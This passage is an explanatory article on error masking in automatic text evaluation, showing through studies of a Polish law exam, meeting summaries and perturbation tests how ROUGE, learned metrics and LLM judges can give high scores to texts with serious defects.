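# Error masking in automatic evaluation of text: when a score hides defects that a reader would notice

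## How one score can hide an error

Automatic evaluation of text uses software instead of human readers to judge the quality of writing. Developers depend on it to compare summarisers, translation systems and chatbots, which produce far more text than anyone could read. The software often gives a text a holistic score, a single number for its overall quality. Error masking occurs when a text contains a defect that a careful reader would notice, but the score does not fall, or even rises.

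A Polish law exam from 2025 shows in detail how far such a score can differ from an expert's assessment. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, must draft a judgment from a written set of facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models draft one under exam conditions: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller Polish model. The real examining committee marked the drafts. The researchers then used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, as an LLM judge (a large language model that evaluates text) to mark the same drafts. GPT-4o had marking criteria taken from the committee's documents and a list of twelve points from the correct solution.

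| Draft by | Total of 100: committee | Total of 100: GPT-4o | Legal provisions, of 30: committee | Legal provisions, of 30: GPT-4o | Language, of 10: committee | Language, of 10: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 | 3 | 8 |

The pass mark is 50, so the committee failed all three drafts and GPT-4o passed all three. The markers differed by one point on the language of the two stronger drafts, but they disagreed about the law. The committee complained that the Claude draft cited articles that do not exist, while GPT-4o commented that some provisions were not fully elaborated, "though correctly referenced". The Bielik draft relied on paragraph 3 of Article 107 of the procurement act. The solution used paragraph 2, under which the buyer should have asked the bidder for the missing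 documents. The committee found that this draft had mistaken the core legal issue. GPT-4o noticed the wrong paragraph but called it a "minor discrepancy" and took off two points.

Three drafts and one judge are a small basis for general conclusions. The committee also knew that machines had written the drafts, because the exam's secrecy rules prevented blind marking, though its members said this did not sway them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these marks are weak evidence of how a judge from late 2026 would do. The case is still useful because it provides both expert marks for each criterion and the judge's stated reasons, which few studies do.

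### The evaluators and their usual test

Word-overlap metrics, of which ROUGE and BLEU are the best known, are one of two kinds of evaluator that predate LLM judges. They compare a text with a reference (a model answer, usually written by a human) and count the words and short word sequences that the two share. Suppose the reference reads "The board approved the budget on 12 March". A summary that changes only the date, to "21 March", contains seven of the eight reference words. A correct paraphrase, "On 12 March the directors passed the spending plan", contains only five, so the false summary scores higher by this count. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) also warns that a summary may do well on ROUGE while introducing a wrong date or figure.

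Learned metrics are designed to compare meaning instead of words. BERTScore passes the generated text and a reference text through a pretrained language model, which represents each word in context as a list of numbers, and then measures how similar the two texts' numbers are. Other learned metrics are trained on human ratings. Learned metrics can give a high score to a paraphrase that word counting would score low, but *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that several of them were insensitive to deliberately planted errors.

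An LLM judge does not need a reference text. It takes instructions in ordinary language, usually with some criteria, along with the text to be graded and its source, if there is one. It returns a score, often with an explanation. LLM judges have spread in large part because the same model can grade both summaries and legal drafts with only a change of prompt.

Researchers test all these evaluators in much the same way. They have people rate a set of texts, run the evaluator on the same texts, and measure how closely the two sets of scores correspond. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists the common variants: correlation with quality ratings, rank correlation between the systems being compared, agreement with people's choices between two answers, and agreement with pooled human labels. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early and influential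 finding that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks.

Measurement theorists call this kind of support convergent validity, meaning that people trust a measure because it correlates with another they already trust. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) doubt that human ratings deserve so much trust. One of their examples is SummEval, a public collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries with human ratings. Of three papers they examined that tested LLM judges on SummEval's fluency ratings, only one gave the judge the definition of fluency that the human raters used, and another gave no definition at all. A judge's scores can evidently correlate with human ratings even when the judge and the raters are assessing somewhat different things.

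That complaint is fair, but correlation would be a poor way to find a rare defect even if the human ratings were perfect. Knowing where an error can get lost between the text and the final score helps explain why.

### Four causes of masking

Sometimes the evaluator does not detect the error. A word-overlap metric cannot distinguish a wrong date from a harmless change of wording, because it only counts matching words. An LLM judge may lack the knowledge to recognise the error, or may mistake polish for substance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes how a GPT-based judge grading clinical text by a GPT model may give high marks to errors that neither system can reliably recognise. If GPT-4o's comment is a fair guide to what it detected, it also missed the non-existent articles in the Claude draft.

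In other cases the evaluator identifies the error but does not deduct for it. Article 107 comes close to this. GPT-4o, the judge, identified a fault central to the case but deducted only two points out of 100, as if it were a typing error. Because the score did fall, "masking" fits only loosely. Still, someone who saw only the score of 28, without the written comment, would have assumed that GPT-4o had missed the problem.

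The total score can also hide a deduction. The evaluator marks the text down on the relevant quality, but high marks on other qualities outweigh the loss, or rounding removes it.

Finally, the rubric, which is the written list of criteria for grading a text, may not cover the error. If a rubric for news summaries covers only fluency, organisation and relevance, a judge that follows it will not deduct marks for an invented quotation. The Polish rubric did not have this gap, since it assigned 30 points to the criterion on which the drafts failed.

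These causes can occur together, and the score does not show which are present. They need different fixes, because a more knowledgeable judge helps little if the rubric omits the error, and a longer rubric does not help a judge that cannot recognise it. *What's under the hood* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024) infers masking from correlations between errors and scores over many summaries, whereas the definition here applies to a single text.

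### The arithmetic of averaging

Averaging and rounding can hide a deduction. Suppose an evaluator scores five qualities from 1 to 5, weights them equally, and reports the average as a whole number. A text that earns 5, 5, 5, 5 and 3 averages 4.6, which rounds to 5. The 3 might be for factual accuracy, but someone who sees only the final score can't know that.

If the total is a weighted average whose weights add up to 1, a drop of $d$ points in a quality of weight $w$ lowers the total by $w \times d$. A 2-point drop in a quality of weight 0.2 therefore lowers the total by 0.4, and a text that would otherwise score a perfect 5 still rounds to 5 as long as the loss is below 0.5. Adding a quality reduces the weight of the others. With nine equally weighted qualities, a text can get the lowest mark of 1 on one quality and 5 on the rest and still round to 5, because it loses only 4/9 of a point.

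Reporting decimals helps less than one might hope. A text with 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4 also averages 4.6. One of these texts has two slight blemishes and the other may have a disqualifying fault, and their totals are the same to any number of decimal places. The trouble lies in compensatory scoring, that is, in combining scores so that strength in one quality can offset failure in another. (The sum also takes for granted that the evaluator can give a 3 beside four 5s. Under a halo effect, where a general impression colours the separate scores, the 3 may drift upwards before any averaging begins.)

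The Polish marks show how far high marks on other criteria can offset a zero in a compensatory total. If GPT-4o had agreed with the committee that every draft deserved zero for legal provisions, and had changed no other mark, its totals would have been 60, 62 and 57. All three drafts would still have reached the 50 points needed to pass the law exam, with no credit for their use of the law. The actual exam guards against this by also requiring that the judgment contain no cardinal error, however good its style.

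### Why a high correlation proves little

Suppose an evaluator measures everything that matters about a text, without noise, except for one defect that it does not detect at all. Let $X$ be the quality of the text apart from the defect, on a scale where its standard deviation is 1. The defect occurs in 5% of texts and lowers the true score by two standard deviations, enough to move an average text to about the bottom fortieth if quality follows a bell curve. The true score is then $T = X - 2D$, where $D$ is 1 if the defect is present and 0 if it is not. The evaluator reports $X$.

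If the defect strikes independently of everything else, the variance of the true score is the variance of $X$ plus four times the variance of $D$, or 1 + 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 1.19. The covariance between the evaluator's score and the true score is 1. The correlation is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 4 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}} \approx 0.92.$$

Most people who build evaluators would be delighted with 0.92. Yet the detection rate, the share of errors that the evaluator registers, is zero.

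Rarer defects are even harder to detect from the correlation. If the same defect occurs in 1% of texts, the correlation rises to 0.98. Even if a defect that rare lowers quality by five standard deviations, as a dangerous dose might in an otherwise good medical answer, the correlation is still about 0.90. With the original defect, the correlation falls to 0.71 only when half of all texts have it.

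These figures assume that the defect is independent of the text's other qualities, which is the assumption most likely to fail. The correlation is somewhat higher still if the defect tends to occur in texts that are weak anyway, because the evaluator marks many of them down for other reasons, and it is lower if the defect occurs mostly in texts that are otherwise excellent. The figures also make the generous assumption that the evaluator is perfect in all other respects. Real correlations are much further from 1, which makes the blind spot harder to notice among the many other reasons for the shortfall.

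Correlation also ignores the level and spread of the scores. Across the three Polish drafts, the committee's totals and GPT-4o's have a correlation of 0.80, even though the committee failed all three drafts and GPT-4o passed them all. Three points are too few to support any statistical conclusion.

### When poor texts are rare

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, measured the thing that correlation leaves out. They used the SummEval summaries and took as their standard the ratings of three people who had themselves developed summarisation systems. A summary counted as poor on a given quality if these developers rated it 1, 2 or 3 out of 5. The researchers then asked a range of LLM judges to rate the same qualities and checked how many of the poor summaries each judge also placed at 3 or below. The results for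 GPT-4, one of the best judges in the study and by now a very old model, were these:

| Quality | Share of summaries that were poor | Share of the poor ones that GPT-4 found | Share of GPT-4's alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence (organisation) | 41% | 48% | 79% |
| Consistency (faithfulness to the source) | 10% | 71% | 65% |
| Fluency | 7% | 43% | 52% |
| Relevance | 21% | 69% | 44% |

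The judge therefore approved half of the badly organised summaries, giving them a 4 or a 5. Li and colleagues point out that a developer who wants to find faults still needs someone to read all the summaries that the judge approved.

For fluency, overall agreement would have revealed little about how well GPT-4 detects poor summaries. Of a thousand such summaries, about 71 would be poor. At the rates in the table, GPT-4 would catch 31 of them, miss 40 and wrongly flag about 28 sound ones, so it would agree with the developers on roughly 932 summaries. Approving every summary unread would result in agreement on 929.

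The judge scored one quality at a time, so averaging across qualities cannot explain these misses. GPT-4 must have either missed the faults or detected them and still given a 4. Li and colleagues read some of the disagreements and found that GPT-4 had trouble with very short summaries and with those that copied the opening of the article. Other disagreements arose because the models flagged spelling errors that the developers had let pass.

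Li and colleagues found that averaging the scores of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and LLaMA-3-70B identified poor texts only slightly better than the best single judge did. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of poor texts found with the share of flagged texts that were in fact poor, and has a maximum of 1. The panel scored 0.49 on poor fluency, against 0.47 for the best single judge, and 0.72 on poor consistency, against 0.69. Panels of three weaker models brought little or no gain. These results are roughly what one would expect if the judges tend to miss the same texts.

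The pattern persists in newer models. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna on pairs of English sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A benchmark labels one sentence of each pair as acceptable, and about twenty people had judged every pair. In 19 of the 348 pairs, no more than half of the judges agreed with the label. When the models had to choose the better sentence, they agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9% to 20% of the pairs with a doubtful label, while a single human judge found 47%.

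Nineteen pairs is a small sample, and choosing between two sentences is very different from grading an essay. On a larger French set with 112 doubtful pairs, the same models came closer to human performance, finding 38% to 46% of them, while a single human found 50%. When the models rated each English sentence separately instead of choosing between two, they found 38% to 52% of the doubtful pairs. But in both languages, rating sentences separately also raised more false alarms, in the worst case on over 23% of the pairs whose labels most people supported. High agreement with low detection therefore depends partly on how the question is asked, and changing the question to detect more errors also means discarding more sound items.

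Agreement with humans is also a difficult test to rely on because it depends on which humans are asked. SummEval reports the ratings of its three experts and five crowdworkers separately. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, ran one judge, the open model Qwen2.5-32B, over all 1,600 summaries. Its scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the quality being rated, and between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so they were not answering at random. They were responding to something different from the experts, whose ratings predicted theirs no better than the judge's scores did. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) adds that pooling the labels of raters who disagree often makes LLM judges look as good as humans or better. An error counts as masked only if a careful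 reader would have caught it, so any study of error masking has to say who that reader is.

### Noise and leniency

Noise in an evaluator's scores can look like masking. An LLM judge may give the same text a 4 today and a 5 tomorrow, so a defective text will sometimes outscore a better one by chance. Chehbouni and colleagues use measurement theory to distinguish random error, which is a problem of reliability, from systematic error, which is a problem of validity. Masking, as a property of an evaluator, is systematic. Averaging more scores from the same judge reduces noise but does not correct masking.

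The difference matters when testing a judge on a sound text and a damaged copy of it. Suppose that repeated scores of one text follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the damage lowers the judge's average score by 0.4. If each version is scored once, the damaged copy will score higher more than a quarter of the time, even though this judge masks nothing. If each version is scored 25 times and the averages are compared, that happens about once in 400 trials. If the gap is still missing after that many repetitions, noise is no longer a plausible explanation.

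Consistent scores are not necessarily accurate. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges graded legal reasoning on human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, they agreed with one another far more than the human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet each correlated only weakly with the human consensus, at 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges share a scoring pattern of their own. That seems right, but with human agreement as low as 0.09, there was little consensus to compare the judges with.

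Uneven leniency is the other failing. If a marker adds ten points to every text, a defect that should lower the score by five points still does, and subtracting ten restores the correct marks. GPT-4o's leniency varied between texts. It scored the GPT-4.1 draft 51 points higher than the committee did, the Claude draft 60 points higher and the Bielik draft 77 points higher. The worst text gained the most, the spread shrank from 29 points to 5, and no single correction would restore the committee's marks.

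Even uniform leniency can mask errors when a scale has a maximum score. If an evaluator adds two points to every mark on a five-point scale, a text that deserves a 3 and a text that deserves a 5 both receive a 5, and no later correction to the scores can recover the difference.

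## Meeting summaries: measuring masking by error type

An evaluator can correlate closely with overall quality and still miss every instance of one error type. Correlating its scores with each error type separately can reveal this, and Kirstein and colleagues did so in 2024 for meeting summaries. They defined a metric as masking an error type if the correlation between its scores and the presence of the error is near zero (texts with the error score about the same as those without it) or positive (texts with the error tend to score higher).

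The meetings come from QMSum, a public collection of transcripts from university research groups, product design teams and parliamentary committees. The average transcript is about 9,000 words long and its human-written reference summary about 70, so a summariser has many chances to leave out a decision or credit it to the wrong person. The researchers had five language models summarise each of 35 meetings. Three were older models trained on QMSum (LED, DialogLED and PEGASUS-X), and the other two were GPT-3.5 and the small open model Zephyr-7B.

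Four graduate students checked all 175 summaries against the transcripts, spending about 43 minutes on each, without knowing which model had written it. They marked whether each summary contained each of eight error types: omission (an important point is missing or lacks detail), redundancy, wrong references (a statement credited to the wrong person), incorrect reasoning (a conclusion that the discussion does not support), hallucination (content that contradicts the meeting or never occurred in it), incoherence, linguistic inaccuracy, and structural disorganisation (events in the wrong order). Their answers agreed well, at 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For LED's summaries, they also rated the impact of each error type from 1 to 5.

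### A correlation for each error type

Point-biserial correlation is ordinary correlation for the case where one of the two variables has only two values. Here that variable is 1 if a summary contains the error and 0 if it does not. The formula is

$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where $M_1$ is the average score of the summaries with the error, $M_0$ is the average score of those without it, $s$ is the standard deviation of all the scores, and $p$ is the share of summaries with the error. A useful evaluator should produce a negative number. For example, 9 of LED's 35 summaries contained a hallucination. If those nine scored one standard deviation lower on average than the other 26, the correlation would be −0.44.

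Kirstein and colleagues calculated these correlations only for LED's summaries, whose errors varied most. The table gives five of their ten metrics, with an asterisk marking statistical significance at the 5% level. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with the reference. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model (here GPT-2) predicts the text. LENS is a learned metric built to rate simplified texts. QuestEval checks facts by generating questions from one text and looking for the answers in another.

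| Error type | LED summaries with it, of 35 | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Perplexity | LENS | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 31 | −0.40* | −0.16 | −0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Redundancy | 14 | 0.17 | 0.22 | −0.10 | −0.38* | −0.05 |
| Wrong references | 4 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 0.44* | −0.17 | 0.16 |
| Incorrect reasoning | 7 | −0.18 | −0.06 | −0.32 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Hallucination | 9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
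| Incoherence | 13 | −0.30 | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | 3 | −0.12 | −0.01 | 0.24 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Structural disorganisation | 20 | −0.41* | −0.26 | −0.17 | 0.45* | −0.28 |

ROUGE-1 was lower for summaries with omissions (−0.40), as expected, since missing content usually means missing words. It hardly varied with hallucination (0.05), which is consistent with how little a wrong date changes the score.

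More surprisingly, summaries with hallucinations tended to score higher on QuestEval, which is meant to check facts (correlation 0.26). When the researchers used impact ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, the correlation was 0.34 for QuestEval and 0.35 for BLEU, both reported as significant. They suspect that QuestEval's automatically generated questions are not rigorous enough to expose invented details.

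Overall, the researchers found that about a third of the combinations of metric and error type show masking. In the full table, 30 of the 80 correlations (38%) are positive. But the definition of masking also covers correlations near zero, and the researchers set no cut-off for "near". If it means anything above −0.1, the count rises to 44, more than half.

### How much a near-zero correlation can prove

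With only 35 summaries, a correlation must reach about 0.33 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Only two of the 30 positive correlations do. ROUGE-1's correlation of 0.05 with hallucination is compatible with a true value from about −0.29 to 0.38, so these data can't show whether its scores are unrelated to hallucinations or moderately lower for summaries that contain them.

Even the significant results need some caution, because 80 tests at the 5% level would produce about four by chance if no metric reacted to any error. The full table has ten, six of them for structural disorganisation. A strict correction for 80 tests would raise the significance threshold to a correlation of about 0.55, and no correlation in the table reaches that.

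The frequency of the error also affects the correlation, because the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ shrinks as an error becomes rare. Suppose a metric scores affected summaries half a standard deviation lower on average, whichever error they contain. The correlation would be −0.25 for structural disorganisation, which occurred in 20 of the 35 summaries, and −0.16 for wrong references, which occurred in four. The metric would therefore look closer to masking wrong references, even though both errors lower the score by the same amount.

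Very common errors cause the same problem. Since 31 of the 35 summaries had omissions, ROUGE-1's correlation of −0.40 with the presence of omissions depends on how the other four scored. ROUGE-1 evidently gave those four higher scores, but its correlation with the *impact* of omissions was 0.07, so there is no sign that it distinguished slightly incomplete summaries from badly incomplete ones.

Perplexity raises a different problem, because a lower perplexity is better. The table's caption explains a negative correlation as a worsening score, but Kirstein and colleagues do not state whether they reversed the sign for perplexity. If they did not, the 0.44 for wrong references means that GPT-2 found those summaries harder to predict, and the metric was marking them down. Their discussion is no help here. In one place they write that perplexity favours wrong references, and in another they describe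 it as "particularly sensitive" to them, right after crediting LENS with penalising redundancy. So one of the only two significant cases of masking may really be a case of detection. (The other is LENS and structural disorganisation, at 0.45. LENS mainly rates simplification within sentences, so it has little reason to register the order of events.)

Errors also occur together, but each correlation covers only one error type. Suppose a metric takes 5 points off for a hallucination, but summaries with hallucinations are also longer, which adds 7 points for word overlap. Those summaries will score 2 points higher on average, so the correlation will be positive even though the metric lowers its score for every hallucination. Similarly, a metric that cannot detect hallucinations will correlate negatively with them if the same summaries are badly organised. Planting an error in a copy of a text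 and scoring both versions avoids this problem, because everything else stays the same.

*Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2025), from the same group, offers a partial check on a larger dataset of 170 annotated summaries of QMSum meetings, again written by five models but with slightly different error definitions. ROUGE again failed to penalise hallucination. ROUGE-1's correlation with it was 0.13, and that of ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest shared sequence of words, was 0.19 and statistically significant. However, ROUGE-1's correlation with omission weakened from −0.40 to 0.01. Pooling five models has its own drawback, since a correlation may partly reflect which model wrote the summary, but results seen only once, in 35 summaries, deserve little weight on their own.

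### MESA: one error type at a time

The 170 summaries served to test MESA, the group's own evaluator, which is an LLM judge running on GPT-4o. When the researchers asked a model about all eight error types at once, it often gave every type the same score and sometimes confused their definitions. MESA therefore assesses each type separately, in three steps:

1. The model receives the definition of one error type, the summary and the transcript. It lists every passage where the error might occur, including doubtful ones, with its reasons.
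2. It goes through the list, decides which candidates are real error instances, and rates the severity of each from 0 to 10.
3. It considers those instances and gives the summary an impact score for that error type, from 0 (no impact) to 5 (very high impact), along with its confidence in the score.

Each step can include a discussion in which one instance of the model drafts an answer, three others independently challenge and revise it, and a moderator combines their responses. In an optional stage called self-training, another instance compares MESA's scores and reasoning with human annotations and writes a report on how they differ for each error type. MESA adds this report to its later prompts without retraining the model.

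The researchers illustrate the three steps with a summary of a meeting about database formats. When asked for a score in a single step, the judge mentioned some omissions but said that they "slightly reduce the comprehensiveness of the summary". With three steps, it listed the missing arguments for and against each format and described the omissions as significantly impairing a reader's understanding of the decision. GPT-4o similarly misjudged severity in the Polish law exam when it referred to a "minor discrepancy", though nobody has tried the three steps on that draft.

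Across the dataset, using three steps instead of one raised the balanced accuracy of hallucination detection from 71.0% to 77.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of sound texts that the judge passes, so guessing yields 50%. The average gain across all eight error types was about 3.5 points, and hallucination remained the hardest type to detect.

The main comparison is with G-Eval-4, an established GPT-4 judge. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) describes G-Eval's usual format: the prompt contains one criterion, a set of evaluation steps, the text and a form for the score, and the final rating weights the possible scores by the probability that the model assigns to each. Kirstein and colleagues adapted it to their eight error types and gave it the transcripts. These are the correlations with the presence of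 each error, where a more negative number is better:

| Error type | G-Eval-4 | MESA with discussion, before self-training | MESA with discussion, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | −0.13 | −0.30 | −0.27 |
| Repetition | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.69 |
| Incoherence | −0.24 | −0.38 | −0.63 |
| Coreference (who or what is meant) | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| Hallucination | −0.26 | −0.18 | −0.33 |
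| Language | −0.21 | −0.46 | −0.52 |
| Structure | −0.21 | −0.35 | −0.43 |
| Irrelevance | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.21 |

After self-training, MESA did better than G-Eval-4 on every error type. The improvement was large for incoherence and language but modest for hallucination, where the correlation went from −0.26 to −0.33. With 170 summaries, each of those two correlations has a margin of error of about 0.14. The researchers tested whether each correlation differed from zero, but not whether the evaluators differed from each other.

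Before self-training, MESA's correlation with hallucination was weaker than G-Eval-4's, so its advantage on that error type depends on the feedback from human annotations. The researchers do not say whether this feedback came from different summaries than the ones they tested on. If the two sets overlapped, the last column overstates how well MESA would do on new summaries.

The correlations are also lower than MESA's detection accuracy would suggest. A balanced accuracy of 77.6% normally implies a correlation of around 0.5 between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, unless the error is extremely rare or almost universal. Yet three-step MESA without discussion or self-training reached only −0.14 for hallucination, and other error types show a similar mismatch. Kirstein and colleagues do not say whether they correlated the score for each error type or MESA's combined quality score.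 If they used the combined score, averaging may explain much of the difference.

MESA was also too strict. Before self-training, its impact scores differed from the human scores by an average of 2.5 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.9 for G-Eval-4. Self-training reduced MESA's gap to 1.7. The researchers attribute the strictness to MESA's longer search for errors, which finds minor ones that human annotators would forgive.

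### How the final average hides the findings

MESA's last step combines the eight impact scores into a single quality score:

$$\text{impact} = \frac{\sum_n s_n c_n i_n}{\sum_n c_n i_n}, \qquad \text{quality} = 1 + 9 \times \frac{5 - \text{impact}}{5}.$$

Here $s_n$ is the score for an error type, from 0 to 5, $c_n$ is the model's confidence in it, from 0 to 1, and $i_n$ is a fixed importance weight. The weight is 1.1 for omission, hallucination and irrelevance, 0.9 for repetition, incoherence and language, and 1.0 for coreference and structure. The eight weights sum to 8. Quality runs from 1 to 10.

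If a summary has a hallucination of the maximum impact, 5, and no other error, and the model is fully confident about all eight scores, the combined impact is 5 × 1.1 / 8 = 0.69 and the quality score is 8.8 out of 10. The summary might say that a committee approved a budget it had rejected. MESA would have found the passage, rated it as severe and given the worst possible score for hallucination, but someone who saw only the 8.8 would think the summary was good.

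A summary with a barely noticeable fault of each of the eight types scores 1 on every type, which gives it an impact of 1 and a quality of 8.2. It ranks below the summary with the false budget decision.

The importance weights make little difference. If hallucination had the same weight as every other error type, the first summary would score 8.9 instead of 8.8. To bring the score down to 5 out of 10, the hallucination weight would have to be nearly eight times its present value. The confidence term makes the masking worse when the judge's confidence in an error is low. If its confidence is half for the hallucination score and full for the seven zeros, quality rises to 9.3, even though a doubtful finding of a grave error is a good reason to have a person check the summary.

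This is compensatory scoring, and it partly cancels the benefit of the three steps. MESA could remedy this simply by reporting the eight separate scores it already has, or by limiting the total when one of them indicates a severe error.

### Human labels can average too

Human readers do something similar when they give a whole summary one label. Benchmarks usually treat a summary as faithful to its source only if every sentence is. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether human labels follow this rule in *Averaging Bias*. They had five open language models separately judge each sentence in summaries from four benchmarks. They then compared the human label for the whole summary with the minimum of the sentence judgments, which applies the rule, and with their average.

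On two benchmarks, the average correlated better with the human labels than the minimum did for all five models, and on the other two it did so for three of the five. On HaluEval, the largest benchmark, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, had a correlation of 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the minimum. Model mistakes may explain the difference, since a single false alarm changes the minimum completely but shifts the average only a little. The researchers checked the models against human judgments of individual sentences and found their error rates low enough for the comparison to hold. They also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labeled "faithful" and found that 61 were unfaithful.

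An evaluator that averages will agree more closely with labels like these than one that applies the strict rule. A developer who picks the evaluator with the highest agreement may therefore pick the one that masks more errors. The annotators in the meeting studies answered a separate question for each error type, so a favourable overall impression was less likely to hide a single serious error.

### Reporting the scores separately

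The group's later paper, *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), dropped the combined score and reported MESA's eight impact scores separately. It introduced FRAME, a summariser that extracts facts from the transcript, checks them, and writes the summary only from those it keeps. Compared with GPT-4o summarising QMSum meetings directly, FRAME lowered the median impact of both hallucination and omission from 3 to 1, but its ROUGE-1 score fell from 37.7 to 22.9. A developer who relied on ROUGE would have rejected the summariser that, according to MESA, made much less serious errors. The researchers attributed the lower ROUGE score to FRAME organising its summaries differently from the references. GPT-4o powered both FRAME and the judge, so these results call for some caution.

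The same paper introduced P-MESA, which assesses whether a summary suits a particular reader. Balanced accuracy combines misses and false alarms, but the paper also reports them separately for P-MESA. On factuality, P-MESA missed 7.2% of the errors and raised false alarms on 9.4% of the sound summaries. The test used only 48 summaries, so changing one verdict would move either rate by at least two percentage points.

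*Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026) also reports errors by type. An automatic evaluator labelled 3,224 claims as fabricated across the benchmark, about 2,600 of them in summaries of public White House material. An average score for the benchmark would not have shown that these errors were concentrated in one kind of meeting.

Separate scores for each error type are only as reliable as the judge's ability to recognise that type. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) tested two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 192 summaries of conversations between people and chatbots, in which human annotators had marked naturally occurring errors. With the paper's error definitions in the prompt, the models detected hallucinations with balanced accuracies of 67% and 68%. Accuracy varied widely across narrower error types. GPT-5 reached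 83% on conversational turns that the summary had skipped, but only 55% on changed meaning, such as a request for a mushroom recipe that becomes a request for tofu. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52% on changed meaning, barely better than guessing. Ramnath and colleagues suggest that the models accept changes of meaning more readily than the human annotators, who marked them fairly strictly.

*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) found a similar split between completeness and faithfulness in meeting minutes. Two people checked 741 facts that an LLM judge had already labelled. The judge had marked about 79% of the facts in the faithfulness check as supported, so the researchers drew equal numbers of accepted and rejected facts to prevent high agreement from simply approving everything. On completeness, the judge agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other, but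 on faithfulness it agreed with them less than they agreed with each other.

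## Chatbot answers: planting errors and watching the score

A paired test can isolate the effect of a single error on the score, which the meeting studies could not do. The tester takes a good answer, introduces one known error into a copy, and has the evaluator score both. The copy should score lower. If it doesn't, and noise can't explain the result, the evaluator has masked the error. Repeating this with many answers gives a detection rate for each error type. Nobody has to rate the answers' overall quality, but someone has to confirm that each change really makes the answer worse.

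### Early tests on metrics

Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, tested 25 automatic metrics in this way, on tasks that ranged from translation to image captions. They wrote 34 templates, each of which damages one quality of a text by, for example, dropping words, adding a "not" or swapping a name. One template turns "Cameron is the director of Titanic" into "Kate is the director of Titanic". Fifteen computer science graduates rated how much harm each template does, and the researchers compared this penalty with the change in the metric's score:

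$$s = (h' - h) - (f' - f)$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the human scores for the original and the damaged text, and $f$ and $f'$ are the metric's scores, all on a scale from 0 to 1. If people lower the score by 0.8 for the wrong director and the metric lowers it by 0.05, then $s$ = −0.8 + 0.05 = −0.75. A strongly negative value suggests masking. The researchers also made harmless edits, such as "two hours" for "2 hours". For these edits, a positive value means the metric lowered the score for a harmless change.

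BERTScore and two other learned metrics were among those that correlated best with human ratings. But when a translation contained a changed name, a changed number or an added negation, their scores differed substantially from the human ones. One weakness of the method is that it averages the human penalty over the whole template, so a trivial wrong number counts the same as a disastrous one.

Tianxing He and colleagues damaged texts more and more heavily and expected the average score to fall at every step. BERTScore failed this test when they cut the ends off news summaries. BERTScore combines recall (how much of the reference the summary covers) with precision (how much of the summary matches the reference). Cutting lowered recall but raised precision, and the two changes cancelled out. The researchers also gave UniEval, another learned metric, a text consisting only of the claim that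 it was a coherent, consistent and relevant summary. This text scored 0.905, while human summaries averaged 0.864. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) is a recent version of the graded test in which language models do the damage, on a six-level scale.

### FBI: 2,400 altered answers

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, applied the paired test to LLM judges. Their collection, called FBI, has 22 categories of damage in four groups:

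- **Long-form writing:** spelling, grammar, consistency, order of events, coherence and vagueness.
- **Facts:** wrong names, numbers or claims, and missing facts.
- **Following instructions:** doing less or more than the user asked, ignoring the format or sequence, and making false assumptions about the request.
- **Reasoning:** wrong calculations, formulas, units or final answers.

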